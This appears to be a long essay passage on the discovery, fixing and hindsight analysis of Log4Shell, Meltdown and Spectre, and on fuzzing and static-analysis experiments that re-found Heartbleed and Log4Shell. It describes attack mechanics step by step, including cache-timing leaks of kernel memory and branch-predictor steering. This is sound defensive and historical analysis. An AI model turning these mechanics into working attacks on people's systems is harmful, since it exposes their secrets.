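On 24 November 2021, the Alibaba Cloud engineer emailed Apache's security address and the Log4j project's private mailing list. The Board's account starts with that email, so it doesn't explain what led the engineer to Log4j. Grobmeier recalls seeing the words "remote code execution" on a list that was normally quiet, closing his email program, and returning an hour later. Within a day, the team had acknowledged the report and realised that the flaw affected major Apache projects including Struts, Druid and Flink.

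Apache judged that Log4j was too widely used for an embargo, in which the affected parties keep a flaw secret until everyone has a fix. The developers therefore worked on the code in public from 29 November, without announcing why. One change would stop Log4j from expanding lookups in messages by default, and another would restrict its use of JNDI. Kozak publicly justified the first change by calling message lookups confusing and a waste of processing time on every logged event. He added that searches of public code on GitHub and programmers' questions on Stack Overflow had found no sign of anyone using the feature. The feature that exposed so many machines to attack may therefore have had almost no intentional users.

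The team committed the fix on 5 December and published a release candidate the next day, which began a customary three-day vote. On 9 December the engineer wrote again to say that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly obscured screenshot of an exploit. Its post analysed the release candidate, so the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had discovered the flaw by studying the fix. The Board could not confirm this, and BoundaryX did not answer its questions.

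Grobmeier remembers the engineer sending another email at about this time to report that the fix did not work. The Board's timeline includes only the warning about WeChat. In both accounts, the team abandoned its original schedule, and version 2.15.0 became available on 10 December.

The fix was still incomplete. Programs can attach background information to their log messages, such as the current user's name, and administrators can place that information in a *layout*, the template for each line. Apache's *JNDI lookups in layout (not message patterns) enabled in Log4j2 < 2.16.0* explains that Log4j continued to expand lookups there, so the attack could still work if a stranger had supplied the user name. Apache had initially advised people who could not upgrade immediately to use the switch added in version 2.10.0, but the same problem undermined that advice.

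Four releases followed one another within three weeks.

| Version | Vulnerability published | Problem it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 December | Log4Shell, in its most common form |
| 2.16.0 | 14 December | Attackers could still run code in some configurations |
| 2.17.0 | 18 December | Attackers could make a program stop working |
| 2.17.1 | 28 December | Someone able to change Log4j's configuration file could make it run remote code |

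To fix Heartbleed, OpenSSL's programmers only had to add the missing comparison, but the Log4j team had no standard to return to and had to decide how much of its design to withdraw. It first made message lookups optional and restricted what JNDI could reach. In version 2.16.0 it disabled JNDI by default, and Goers, in *Remove support for Lookups in messages*, removed message lookups entirely.

### What a review in 2013 could have found

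Ko filed his request with a finished patch on 17 July 2013, and the Log4j team reviewed and accepted it the next day. Grobmeier says the team accepted it "without hesitation" because JNDI was a core feature of Java and adding support for it seemed logical. Log4j 2 was still in beta, so few people noticed or questioned the change. The project had only recently recovered from years of near-inactivity after its founder left, and its volunteers were rewriting the whole library.

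The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone with enough experience of JNDI's security implications could have caught the flaw at that point, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one. A technology company told the Board that security-oriented design reviews and threat models might also have prevented it. In a threat model, developers write down what attackers could control and what they might gain.

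The Board's conclusion seems right, but it benefits from hindsight. Java's documentation described references and factories in 2013, so an expert could have worked out the danger, but Muñoz and Mirosh did not present JNDI injection as a general class of vulnerability until 2016. The reviewer would also have had to look beyond the patch, because Ko had asked for a configuration feature for reasons unrelated to messages from strangers.

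Heartbleed was easier to catch in review because the reviewer had a standard to compare the code with. A Log4j reviewer who compared Ko's patch with his request would have found that they matched. More careful reading might have caught the OpenSSL bug, but to catch the Log4j flaw, a reviewer would have had to ask who else could write a lookup expression, and whether messages should contain such expressions at all.

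### Why the flaw will last

In 2022, the Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, because of how the software spreads. Developers download Log4j free of charge and build it into other products, which may themselves become parts of larger ones. Almost 7,000 open source projects depended on Log4j by mid-December 2021, and nobody had a list of its users. Many organisations did not know which of their systems contained it, so they had to search for it before they could upgrade. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

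The Board did not think an earlier discovery would have avoided this work, because the community would have faced the same search whenever someone found the flaw in a published version. The work would have been of the same kind in 2014, but there would have been far fewer copies to find. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It qualified this finding heavily because many organisations did not collect information about such attacks and reporting was largely voluntary.

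## Meltdown and Spectre: secrets leaked by discarded processor work

OpenSSL's programmers fixed Heartbleed by adding a length check. The best-known Spectre example already contains a correct check of this kind, but the data it protects still leaks because the processor reads the data before it knows the result of the check. Meltdown bypasses the processor's own check on whether a program may read the kernel's memory. Both attacks leak secrets through *transient execution*, the researchers' name for work that a processor starts and later discards.

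### Why processors run ahead

Processors spend much of their time waiting for data. A typical wait for main memory lasts over 100 clock cycles (Horn, 2018, *Reading privileged memory with a side-channel*). Intel's Skylake processors can start four instructions per cycle and have up to 224 under way at once (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019, *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities*). A chip that did nothing during each wait would miss the chance to start hundreds of instructions. Clock speeds had also mostly stopped rising by 2004, so designers tried to gain speed by shortening the waits and doing useful work during them.

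When a program reads from main memory, the processor stores that data and the data immediately around it in a cache. Reading the same location again is then much faster, and any program can detect the difference by timing its own reads.

Out-of-order execution fills the remaining waits with later instructions whose inputs are ready. The processor treats their results as provisional until it *retires* the instructions, which makes the results official. It retires instructions in the order the programmer wrote them. The method goes back to an algorithm that Tomasulo published in 1967.

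Running ahead is harder at a *branch*, where a condition determines which path the program takes. If the condition depends on a number that hasn't yet arrived from main memory, the processor predicts the outcome from what happened the previous times it reached that branch. It saves a copy of its registers and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction was right, it has saved time. Otherwise it restores the registers and takes the other path, having lost little time compared with waiting.

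The processor can execute many instructions before it corrects itself. On the tablet that Kocher and colleagues used for most of their Spectre tests, the attack still worked after they inserted 188 simple instructions between the check and the forbidden read. The correction restores the registers and memory but not the caches, so anything the discarded instructions loaded stays in the caches.

### One byte and 256 timed reads

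*Meltdown* introduces the leak with a small program that attacks nothing. The program deliberately causes an error just before an instruction that reads from an array. The operating system takes over at the error, so that instruction should never run.

The array has 256 sections of 4,096 bytes each, one section for each value a byte can have. The program multiplies a byte by 4,096 to decide where in the array to read. In the experiment the byte was 84, the code for a capital T, so the read would fall 344,064 bytes into the array, at the start of section 84.

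The attacker first makes sure that no part of the array is in the cache. After the error, the attacker reads the start of each section in turn and times each read. In the experiment, section 84 was fast and the other 255 were slow. The processor had carried out the instruction that should never run, which loaded data from section 84 into the cache and so revealed that the byte's value was 84. The wide spacing matters because processors often load neighbouring data in advance, which could make several sections look fast. Intel's processors don't do this across the boundary of a 4,096-byte page.

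Yarom and Falkner had published this way of timing a cache, called *Flush+Reload*, in 2014. Yuval Yarom later co-wrote both the Meltdown and Spectre papers.

### Meltdown

In the small program, the byte belonged to the program already. Meltdown replaces it with a byte from the kernel.

The kernel's memory was within reach because operating systems included it in every program's *address space*, the set of addresses the program can refer to. This let the processor switch quickly between a program and the kernel. Each page of memory has a permission bit that sets whether ordinary programs may access it, and hardware makers recommended relying on that bit. The kernel has to handle every program's data, so its part of the address space covered all the machine's physical memory on Linux and OS X, and most of it on Windows.

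The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker's program asks for one byte at a kernel address. The processor fetches the byte and checks the permission bit at about the same time. The check fails, but the processor does not act on the failure until the instruction retires.
2. In the meantime, the processor carries out the next instructions with the byte it has fetched. They multiply the byte by 4,096 and read the corresponding section of the attacker's array.
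3. The processor raises the fault and discards the byte, along with everything computed from it.
4. The attacker times the 256 sections, and the fast one gives the value of the byte.

A fault normally ends the program, so the researchers needed a way to keep the attack running. They could make the forbidden read in a second process and let that process crash, or install a routine that catches the fault so the program can continue. The fastest method used an Intel feature called TSX, which groups several memory operations so that they all succeed or all fail. If one fails, the processor cancels the group without raising a fault, but it does not undo the changes to the cache.

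Step 2 works only if the next instructions use the secret before the processor clears the register. Otherwise, they use a zero. The researchers therefore made their code retry whenever it saw a zero. If no section of the array was fast, they concluded that the byte really was zero.

Timing 256 sections takes far longer than stealing the byte, so the researchers sent one bit at a time, which needs only one timed read. With TSX, they read kernel memory at up to 503 KB per second and got 0.02% of it wrong. At that speed, copying 8 GB of memory would take four to five hours. They recovered passwords stored in the Firefox browser on one of their own machines. They also read data across *containers*, which some hosting companies use to keep customers apart on a shared machine. For ethical reasons, they took data only from a container they controlled.

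### Spectre

Meltdown reads the kernel's memory from the attacker's own program. In a Spectre attack, another program reads its own memory, which it has every right to do, and the attacker makes it do so at the wrong moment. Suppose a trusted program contains these two lines, and an outsider can choose `x`:

```
if (x < list_size)
    y = probe[list[x] * 512];
```

The first line is a bounds check. If the list has eight entries, the check allows only positions 0 to 7, so the program never officially reads past the end. In a 2019 conference talk, Kocher and colleagues worked through this case with a secret byte, 9, stored somewhere past the end of the list.

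1. The attacker calls the program several times with valid values of `x`, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed. The researchers' demonstration program makes five valid calls for each bad one.
2. The attacker pushes `list_size` out of the cache, so that the processor will have to wait for it.
3. The attacker calls the program with an `x` that points at the secret. While `list_size` is on its way, the processor predicts that `x` is valid, reads the 9 and then reads position 4,608 of `probe`, which is 9 times 512.
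4. `list_size` arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards the work.
5. The attacker times the 256 possible positions in `probe` and finds that the one for 9 is fast.

An attacker who cannot read `probe` has other options, such as calling the program again with a valid `x` and timing its response.

The attacker also needs a program that contains suitable code. Horn's team had not found any exploitable code already in the Linux kernel, so it supplied its own. Linux lets ordinary users give the kernel small programs, which the kernel checks and then runs itself. Horn's programs passed because the kernel checks only the work whose results the processor keeps, and that work stayed within bounds.

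Web browsers run strangers' programs too, and Kocher and colleagues wrote JavaScript that read the memory of the Chrome process it ran in. Chrome's developers had made its clock less precise to hinder timing attacks, so the researchers built their own clock, using a second thread that only counted down in shared memory.

The other Spectre variant exploits, instead of a bounds check, an *indirect branch*, which is a jump whose destination the program looks up while running. Processors predict these destinations too. On the machines the researchers tested, the predictor matched jumps by part of their address and seemed to ignore which program had made them. So the attacker finds a *gadget*, a fragment of code in the victim's memory that would read a secret and leave a trace in the cache. The attacker's own program then trains the predictor by jumping repeatedly to the gadget's address. When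 the victim reaches its own indirect branch and has to wait for the real destination, the processor predicts the gadget's address and starts running the gadget with the victim's access to memory.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a simple Windows program that hashed a secret key together with the start of a file and called a standard pause function between rounds. The two-instruction gadget came from a Windows library. The researchers had not planted a flaw in the program or adapted it to help the attacker.

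The published demonstrations differ a great deal in speed.

| Attack | What the attacker read | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, with TSX | Kernel memory, from an ordinary program | 503 KB per second |
| Meltdown, catching the fault | Kernel memory, from an ordinary program | 123 KB per second |
| Spectre, bounds check (Kocher and colleagues) | Memory of the same process | About 10 KB per second |
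| Spectre, bounds check (Horn) | Kernel memory, from an ordinary program | About 2,000 bytes per second |
| Spectre, indirect branch (Horn) | The host machine's memory, from inside a virtual machine | About 1,500 bytes per second |

The speeds are hard to compare, because Kocher and colleagues had not optimised their code and Horn's exploits crossed boundaries that real systems rely on. Horn's last attack also needed 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 GB of memory. But a private key is at most a few thousand bytes long, so even the slowest of these attacks could read one within seconds once the attacker knew where to look.

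### Why verification passed

According to Hill and colleagues, the industry has left timing out of its definition of a correct processor since IBM's System/360 in 1964. An engineer who ran Meltdown's instructions through verification would therefore have seen a correct result. When a program reads a forbidden address, the architecture requires a fault, and the processor raises one. The registers and memory hold what they should, because the processor has thrown away the byte. In the Spectre example, the architecture requires a program given too large an `x` to skip the second line, and the registers and memory end up as if it had. The only trace is that one of 256 places is now quick to read, and the architecture doesn't specify which places are quick.

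Heartbleed was triggered by a message that hardly anyone sent, but the behavior underlying Meltdown and Spectre is common. A processor discards work every time it predicts a branch wrongly, and the Meltdown researchers note that transient instructions occur practically all the time. Chip makers had therefore triggered this behavior constantly, in verification and in every machine they sold. More test programs of the same kind would not have helped, because the test oracle did not check where the evidence was. Researchers have since built automated tools that look for leaks in a processor's traces instead of errors in its results.

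In their 2019 talk, Kocher and colleagues asked whether Spectre is a bug at all. None of the parts involved had an error for its engineers to fix. The branch predictor learns from past branches, as designed, and the processor restores its registers correctly after a wrong prediction. The victim program is allowed to read the data it reads, and caches are allowed to keep data.

Kocher and colleagues explain in their original paper that people assumed wrong predictions had no "security implications" because processors undo their effects. Hill and colleagues describe the same belief as treating speculation like a "black box" whose inside an attacker could not observe. Nobody had required that the discarded work stay secret, so no test checked whether it did.

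Chip designers knew that caches leak. The Meltdown paper traces that knowledge back more than 20 years and says that industry and academia had accepted the leaks as a trade-off for faster computing. In practice, the programmers who write encryption software had to cope with the leaks, and they learned to keep secrets from influencing which addresses their programs read. But they could only control the instructions that officially run. Even a mathematical proof that a program is safe holds only for the processor behavior included in the proof.

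Programmers could not have solved this problem by testing either. Kocher and colleagues called the situation hopeless for a developer, who might test a program on every chip on sale and still not know whether it would leak secrets on the next one. They regarded Spectre as a symptom of architectures whose guarantees are too weak for secure software, and wanted chip makers to specify which information a processor may expose.

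### How old the flaws are

The dates in the 1990s are inferences, because the 2018 demonstrations used much newer chips. The Meltdown researchers list nine setups where their attack worked, seven in their laboratory and two on rented cloud machines. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen, and on Samsung and Qualcomm chips used in phones. Horn's team also demonstrated it on two other AMD processors and the Arm chip in a Google Nexus 5X phone.

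The inference is stronger for Spectre's mechanism than for Meltdown's. Spectre needs a processor that predicts branches and leaves data in the cache after a wrong prediction. Horn quotes an Intel manual on *implicit caching*, in which data enters the cache although the program may never have officially accessed it. The manual attributes this partly to branch prediction and dates it to the P6 family, which began with the Pentium Pro in 1995. The manual therefore describes the main condition for Spectre on chips of that age, although as of 2018 nobody had demonstrated an attack on one.

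For Meltdown to work, the processor must also pass the forbidden byte to later instructions before it raises the fault, which out-of-order execution does not guarantee. The Meltdown researchers tried several AMD and Arm chips. Their small demonstration program worked on all of them, so those chips kept executing instructions after an illegal access, but the researchers could not extract any kernel memory. They thought a faster version of the attack might succeed, though the chips may instead have withheld the data. Later work found Meltdown-type flaws in some designs from Apple, Arm and IBM, but Intel's use of out-of-order execution since 1995 still shows only that its older chips could have been vulnerable.

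### Warnings before 2017

The idea that a computer can leak secrets through its behavior is much older than Meltdown and Spectre. Hill and colleagues describe a 1970s attack on TENEX, an operating system that compared a password with the user's guess one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker could place the first character of a guess at the end of one page of memory and the rest on the next page, so that the system touched the second page only if the first character was right. By moving the boundary one character at a time, the attacker could learn the whole password. For eight letters, this takes at most 208 guesses instead of up to about 209 billion. The US Department of Defense addressed such leaks in its security criteria of 1983 to 1985, known as the Orange Book.

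In a 1995 academic paper on the security pitfalls of Intel's x86 processors, Sibert, Porras and Lindell warned that programs could signal to each other covertly through the timing of the cache. In a 2006 paper, Wang and Lee described a covert channel that used speculation. It relied on how Intel's Itanium handled data loads that a program requests before it knows whether it needs them.

Both papers are about *covert channels*, in which a program that already holds a secret deliberately signals it to another program. In Meltdown and Spectre, no program with access to the secret has to cooperate, because the processor itself leaks the secret while running instructions whose results it later discards. It would therefore be too harsh to call either paper an ignored warning of Meltdown. Someone in 2006 could have combined the two ideas, but only by asking what a processor reads during work it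 later discards.

According to Hill and colleagues, many computer architects outside security and cryptography regarded side channels as at most a modest concern for private companies. The specialists who did worry about them mostly studied how to recover encryption keys by watching a victim's ordinary instructions.

By 2016 researchers were timing the kernel for a different purpose, to find where it was in memory. Operating systems had begun to place the kernel at a random location each time the machine started, a defence called KASLR, so that an attacker with a kernel bug would not know which addresses to target. Several teams still found it by timing how the processor handled kernel addresses. Gruss and colleagues at Graz University of Technology in Austria designed KAISER to protect the kernel's location. This change to the operating system, published in 2017, removes almost all of the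 kernel from a program's address space while the program runs.

KAISER also stops Meltdown, because the processor can't fetch data from an address that isn't in the program's address space. It came to be used mostly for this purpose, as the main defence against the attack. Four of its six authors went on to co-write the Meltdown paper, in which they call this protection inadvertent.

Anders Fogh, a researcher at the German security company G DATA, came closest in public. He had worked with the Graz group on one of the 2016 timing attacks, and he suspected that speculative execution could let an ordinary program read kernel memory. His experiments failed to retrieve any, but he published the results on 28 July 2017 as *Negative Result: Reading Kernel Memory From User Mode*. He had seen the processor continue past the forbidden read, which he found troubling in itself. His report that the attack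 didn't work might easily have discouraged others from pursuing it.

### Several discoveries in one year

Intel already knew about Spectre when Fogh published, because Horn had reported it on 1 June. Horn's team had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly but thought it unlikely, so the first report left out Meltdown. The team later tested the idea and reported Meltdown shortly before Fogh's post appeared.

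Paul Kocher came to Spectre from cryptography. In 1996 he published the first well-known timing attack on encryption, and he later worked on attacks that measure a device's power consumption. In the 2019 talk, he said the work on Spectre began when a colleague, Mike Hamburg, asked whether speculative execution had any security implications.

Kocher's answer drew on *fault attacks*, in which someone disturbs a chip, for example with a glitch in its power supply, so that it makes a mistake and reveals a secret. A processor that predicts branches makes mistakes in normal operation and then hides them, so the attacker needs no special equipment. Someone trained on fault attacks would wonder what the mistakes expose, whereas a chip designer would mainly want them to be rare and waste little time. Kocher's team heard about Project Zero's overlapping work only after reporting its own results.

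The Graz researchers found Meltdown less independently. They thank Fogh for conversations at two Black Hat conferences in 2016, which they say "ultimately led to the discovery". They also write that they began to investigate because of the activity around the KAISER patch that followed Horn's report. They had designed KAISER as a defence against a rather minor attack, so when operating-system developers hurried to adopt it, they could see that there must be another reason. They knew where to look without being told what the flaw was. Thomas Prescher and Werner Haas of Cyberus Technology, a German company, found Meltdown separately, according to the researchers' website.

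"Independent discovery" therefore describes Horn and Kocher better than it describes the whole group. Even those two drew on the same recent publications. Flush+Reload had made the cache easy to read reliably. By 2016, researchers had shown that programs in separate security domains could affect each other's branch prediction, and had used this to learn where a victim's code was. Horn instead used the effect to steer the victim. People also had more reason to care about programs that share a processor, since cloud companies rent parts of one machine to different customers and browsers run code from every site a user visits.

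Together these changes explain the timing well. The processors were already vulnerable before 2017, but by then a small community had precise tools for observing caches and predictors, knew one another's work, and had started to use the tools on the kernel. Fogh's experience suggests that success depended on the details of the experiment as well as on asking the question. The finders later worked together, and by 2019 Horn and Fogh were both listed as co-authors on the Spectre paper.

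### Later members of the class

In their first paper, Kocher and colleagues expected more attacks because each of the three parts of a Spectre attack can vary. The attacker needs a way to make the processor run ahead on a wrong guess, an ordinary computation that becomes dangerous when this happens, and a way to observe the trace it leaves. The researchers suggested misleading the processor's predictions about returns, the jumps that end a function. They also noted that traces can appear outside caches, since discarded instructions can delay later ones by occupying the processor's multiplier. They called attacks over a network "conceivable".

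Researchers soon carried out several of these ideas. By May 2019, Kocher and colleagues had listed related attacks such as ret2spec and SpectreRSB, which exploit predictions about function returns, and NetSpectre, which works over a network. They ended the list with "more to come". Foreshadow targeted the protected areas Intel had built to keep data safe even from the operating system.

The defences were specific to each variant. KAISER does nothing against Spectre, and the hardware fix that Intel announced in 2018 was for Meltdown. Bounds-check attacks are especially hard to stop in hardware, because the processor has no information about the boundaries a browser sets between websites inside a single process. Programmers first made the processor wait at each dangerous check, which made some programs much slower. Many then forced `x` into the valid range with a simple calculation, so that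 the processor reads something harmless even after a wrong prediction. Hill and colleagues noted in 2019 that this works because processors generally did not yet predict the results of such calculations.

Processors have since started making more kinds of predictions. In January 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Ruhr University Bochum published SLAP and FLOP, two attacks on recent Apple processors. These chips predict the address a program will read next, and some also predict the value the read will return. If the predicted value is wrong, the program briefly computes with incorrect data, and the researchers used this to read information from other websites in a browser.

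Another attack defeated a repair that Intel built into processors after 2018 to stop an ordinary program's training of the branch predictor from affecting the kernel. *Branch Privilege Injection*, described by ETH Zurich researchers in May 2025, exploits a delay in that mechanism. The predictor records new training slightly late, and it labels the program's training as the kernel's if the processor has switched to the kernel in the meantime. The attacker can then steer the kernel much as in the indirect-branch attack of 2018. In September 2025, ETH Zurich researchers described VMScape, an attack in which a virtual machine reads memory from the program that runs it on the host.

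By then every major chip maker knew about this class of flaw and was designing against it. Yet Branch Privilege Injection and VMScape belong to the same indirect-branch family that Horn and Kocher had described more than seven years earlier.

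## Experiments that re-found known flaws with existing tools

On 7 April 2015, exactly a year after OpenSSL announced Heartbleed, Hanno Böck showed that a free fuzzer could find it in an afternoon. Böck ran the Fuzzing Project, which tried to get more people to fuzz free software. Wheeler had argued in 2014 that fuzzing combined with a memory-error detector could have exposed Heartbleed, but he hadn't tried it. Others have since made similar attempts with Log4Shell, Meltdown and Spectre.

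### Six hours to Heartbleed

In *How Heartbleed could've been found*, Böck (2015) used *american fuzzy lop* (afl), a fuzzer by Michal Zalewski of Google's security team. afl adds instructions to a program to track which inputs reach new code, then builds further inputs from those. Because afl notices only crashes, Böck compiled OpenSSL with *Address Sanitizer*, which crashes the program when it detects a memory error. Address Sanitizer makes a program run about 1.8 times slower, compared with about 20 times for the older memory checker Valgrind, which matters because a fuzzer has to run the program millions of times.

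At the time, afl could only mutate files, while OpenSSL receives its messages over a network. So Böck wrote a program in which an OpenSSL client and server performed a *handshake*, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection. The program saved each packet to a file and could substitute a file for any packet. Böck gave afl the first packet as its starting example and ran it against version 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable release. After about six hours, afl reported a crash, which Address Sanitizer traced to an attempted read of 32,768 bytes in the heartbeat function.

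The crash report also shows that OpenSSL was waiting for the client's opening message when it processed the heartbeat, so afl must have turned an ordinary opening packet into a heartbeat request. Wheeler had predicted in his essay that a fuzzer of this type would probably succeed only if its starting examples included a heartbeat. The false length also had to be large, because the sanitizer would not have flagged a read that stayed inside the 17,736-byte buffer.

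Böck tried not to use what he knew about Heartbleed. He first built OpenSSL without its freelist because he had read the claim that the freelist hid the flaw from testing tools, but he later got the same result with the default settings. He also made OpenSSL's random numbers predictable, which had no noticeable effect on the time needed to find the flaw. Some knowledge was harder to set aside. He chose a sanitizer suited to this kind of error, decided to fuzz the handshake, and knew there was something to find. A tester in 2013 could not have known whether six hours without a crash meant that the code was sound.

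Address Sanitizer came out in 2012, the same year as the flawed version of OpenSSL, and Valgrind already existed. Wheeler reports that Christopher Celi of the US standards institute NIST later sent a malicious heartbeat to a vulnerable OpenSSL running under each tool. Both tools detected the over-read, and Address Sanitizer raised no alarm at a normal heartbeat. So for most of the two years that Heartbleed went undiscovered, free tools could have detected it if someone had tested OpenSSL with a heartbeat that gave a false length.

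According to Böck, the fuzzer afl was available but barely known when Heartbleed became public, and he had once failed to get an early version working with Address Sanitizer. He thought afl probably could not have found the flaw in a "straightforward way" at that point. Kostya Serebryany, one of Address Sanitizer's creators, told Böck that he had repeated Böck's result even faster with his own fuzzer, but that too was in 2015.

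### Static analysis before and after disclosure

The makers of commercial static analysis tools checked OpenSSL soon after Heartbleed was announced, and their products missed it. John Regehr, a computer scientist, took a programming class through some of the 151 defects that Coverity's free scanning service had reported in OpenSSL. Heartbleed wasn't among them. Coverity's engineers then tried the current version of their tool with different settings, and it still missed Heartbleed, according to their account on the website of Black Duck, the company that now sells Coverity.

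Lippert (2014), in *Heartbleed and static analysis*, explains that static analysis tools look for *tainted* data, which comes from an untrusted *source* and reaches a dangerous operation, or *sink*, without a check on the way. In Heartbleed, the sink was the heartbeat function's copy, which was easy to see. It was harder to work out that the claimed length came from an untrusted source, because it first passed through several layers of data structures. Coverity's engineers struggled to follow the route even by hand. A tool that traced every such route would be very slow or would overwhelm its users with false alarms.

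Internet protocols send the more significant byte of a two-byte number first, while most PCs store the less significant byte first, so programs usually swap the bytes of numbers that arrive from the network. The engineers' new rule therefore treats a byte-swapped number as tainted and reports it if the program then uses it without a check, for example as the length of a copy. The rule flagged Heartbleed and a handful of other places in OpenSSL, which the engineers hoped were false alarms.

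Others quickly copied the idea. GrammaTech, a competitor, confirmed that its CodeSonar tool could use the same rule, and the GrammaTech author wished he had thought of it. Trail of Bits' *Using Static Analysis and Clang To Find Heartbleed* (2014) describes a similar checker that a programmer began on a Friday night. In *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, Regehr called the idea simple, sensible and obvious "in retrospect".

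GrammaTech's tool could already trace data from the network connection, but its makers had not used this analysis because it was too slow. The tool found the flaw once they switched the analysis on for the right section of code. Wheeler reasonably refuses to count this, since someone who knows where the problem is doesn't need a tool to find it. He found one exception, a free research tool called CQual++, which detected Heartbleed without special configuration. The evidence is an email written eleven days after the disclosure by someone at an unnamed government laboratory, who also described the tool as "a bit difficult to run and interpret".

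### Wheeler's comparison

Wheeler listed the techniques that would have exposed or countered Heartbleed with certainty or high confidence, in rough order of cost. Six of them follow, cheapest first.

| Technique | What would have revealed the flaw | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tests, which check that a program rejects bad input | OpenSSL answers a request that the standard tells it to ignore | Developers have to think about what should not happen |
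| Fuzzing with a memory checker | The checker stops the program at the over-read | Needs more computing time, and someone must interpret the crashes |
| Running the live service with a memory checker | The program stops when someone attacks it | Address Sanitizer adds 73% to running time on average and at least doubles memory use |
| Reviewing every change against a checklist that covers each input field | The reviewer finds a field that nothing validates | Does little for code already in the product |
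| Fuzzing that also examines the replies | The reply is far larger than the request | Someone must describe what a normal reply looks like |
| Static analysis configured for the particular program | The tool learns which data comes from outside | Takes time, and ties the project to one tool |

A developer could have turned the heartbeat standard's rule on false lengths into a negative test with almost no effort. Wheeler thinks developers neglect such tests because ordinary users complain only when correct input gives the wrong result.

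He also explains why some seemingly thorough methods would have failed. Tools that measure *code coverage* record which lines or branches the tests have run, so they could have reported 100% for the heartbeat function even though a check was missing. Sulley, a framework for building fuzzers, calculates the length fields of its messages automatically and by default does not falsify them. A tester could have fuzzed the heartbeat feature with it for weeks and sent only correct lengths.

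### Would anyone have run it?

When Wheeler announced Böck's result on a security mailing list, the first person to question it was Zalewski, the author of the fuzzer, afl. He wrote that someone trying to "discover" a bug they already know about can hardly avoid unconsciously adjusting the experiment until it succeeds. He asked whether anyone would have thought of running the tool this way on this code before the disclosure, and if so, "why haven't they?" Software vendors had told him they had no time for open source projects, but he found that unconvincing because they would have loved the credit. He also asked himself the same question about afl.

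In his reply, Wheeler accepted the point about unconscious adjustment but distinguished between the experiments. Coverity's engineers had designed their rule around Heartbleed, and he expected it to find little beyond a few very similar flaws. Böck had combined two general tools, and his trick for turning network traffic into files would work for other programs. Wheeler suggested that nobody had done this sooner because fuzzers had long examined programs only superficially, they did not detect over-reads, and people needed time to learn that the tools had improved.

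Seth Arnold, writing from an address at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, thought storing packets as files was clever but would not scale far beyond the handshakes of a handful of protocols, and even those took some effort. He wanted afl to handle network connections directly. Given that limit, Böck was partly lucky in his target, because OpenSSL would process a heartbeat before the handshake had finished. If it had answered only after the connection was encrypted, mutating the first packet would never have triggered the flaw.

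In his second message, Zalewski extended the doubt to Codenomicon, whose engineers had found Heartbleed without already knowing about it. Their unusual way of detecting failures felt to him like "a lucky coincidence". Wheeler's account of the product partly supports him. Work on Safeguard, the feature that checked replies, began after an engineer studied a 2012 flaw in user authentication. One of its checks looked for small requests that produce very large replies, because attackers use these to flood other people's networks. Heartbleed set off that warning first and a check for leaked data second. But Codenomicon had deliberately chosen to check replies as well as crashes, which makes this kind of lucky find more likely.

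Böck's experiment is therefore better evidence than the new static-analysis rules, but weaker than finding an unknown bug would have been. He also ran the same setup on the latest OpenSSL, where he had no known bug to look for, and had found nothing by the time he published. Zalewski's objection also applies to later experiments that give language models a known bug to find.

### A detector for remote lookups

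Log4Shell was harder for fuzzers to find because the program neither crashed nor misused memory. Jazzer, Code Intelligence's fuzzer for Java programs, became open source in February 2021. In March it became available in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open source projects, but Log4j was not in OSS-Fuzz at the time.

After the disclosure, Code Intelligence gave Jazzer a detector that reports a critical security issue whenever an input makes the program look up a JNDI address on another computer. Google paid the company $25,000 for the work (Google, 2021), and the two began to fuzz Log4j continuously. The test program in *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer* (Meumertzheim, 2022) is a few lines long and passes the fuzzer's text to Log4j as an error message. In the run it shows, Jazzer assembled a working lookup expression and stopped within 284 seconds.

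Meumertzheim, a Code Intelligence engineer, introduced this result with the words "Hindsight is 20/20". Besides adding the detector, his team had to improve how Jazzer observes `Map.get()`, Java's usual method for looking up a table entry by its key. Log4j stores its lookups by prefix, so Jazzer presumably needed this change to find which prefixes would work. The approach also finds the flaw only when the tester fuzzes Log4j itself. In *Finding the log4j RCE With Fuzzing*, Meumertzheim makes the same point about the company's commercial product, which must include Log4j among the libraries it observes. A company that fuzzed its own web shop and treated Log4j as a finished component would still have missed Log4Shell.

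More generally, he argues that fuzzers already explore programs well, so finding more kinds of vulnerability mostly requires detecting them when they happen. By April 2022 Jazzer also had detectors for several other dangerous events, such as a program passing outside text to the operating system as a command. Each detects a type of failure that security researchers had already described.

### Testing processors against a contract

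Processors lacked even a definition of failure. Researchers supplied one with the *speculation contract*, a written statement of what an attacker is allowed to learn from running a program. Kocher's team had wanted chip makers to provide something like this. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2021) built *Revizor*, a tool that tests real chips against contracts the researchers write themselves.

Suppose a program reads position `y` of a list only if `y` is less than 10, and under the contract an attacker may learn only which addresses the program officially reads. The program should skip the read when `y` is 20 or 30, so those two runs should look identical to an attacker. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, it reads position 20 in one run and position 30 in the other, leaving different traces in the caches. The attacker can then learn something about `y` that should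 stay hidden under the contract.

Revizor automates this comparison:

1. It generates a short random program and many random inputs.
2. It runs the program on a software model of the processor, which records what the contract allows an attacker to see for each input.
3. It runs the same program and inputs on the real chip and measures the traces left in the cache.
4. It looks for two inputs that the contract treats as indistinguishable but whose cache traces differ.

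The method doesn't require the tester to know the chip's internal design or which instructions are dangerous. On an ordinary desktop PC with an Intel processor, the tool found the bounds-check form of Spectre in just under five minutes on average. It also found three other known kinds of leak, the slowest in about 73 minutes. The researchers concluded that these leaks were not hard to find, because they show up in many programs.

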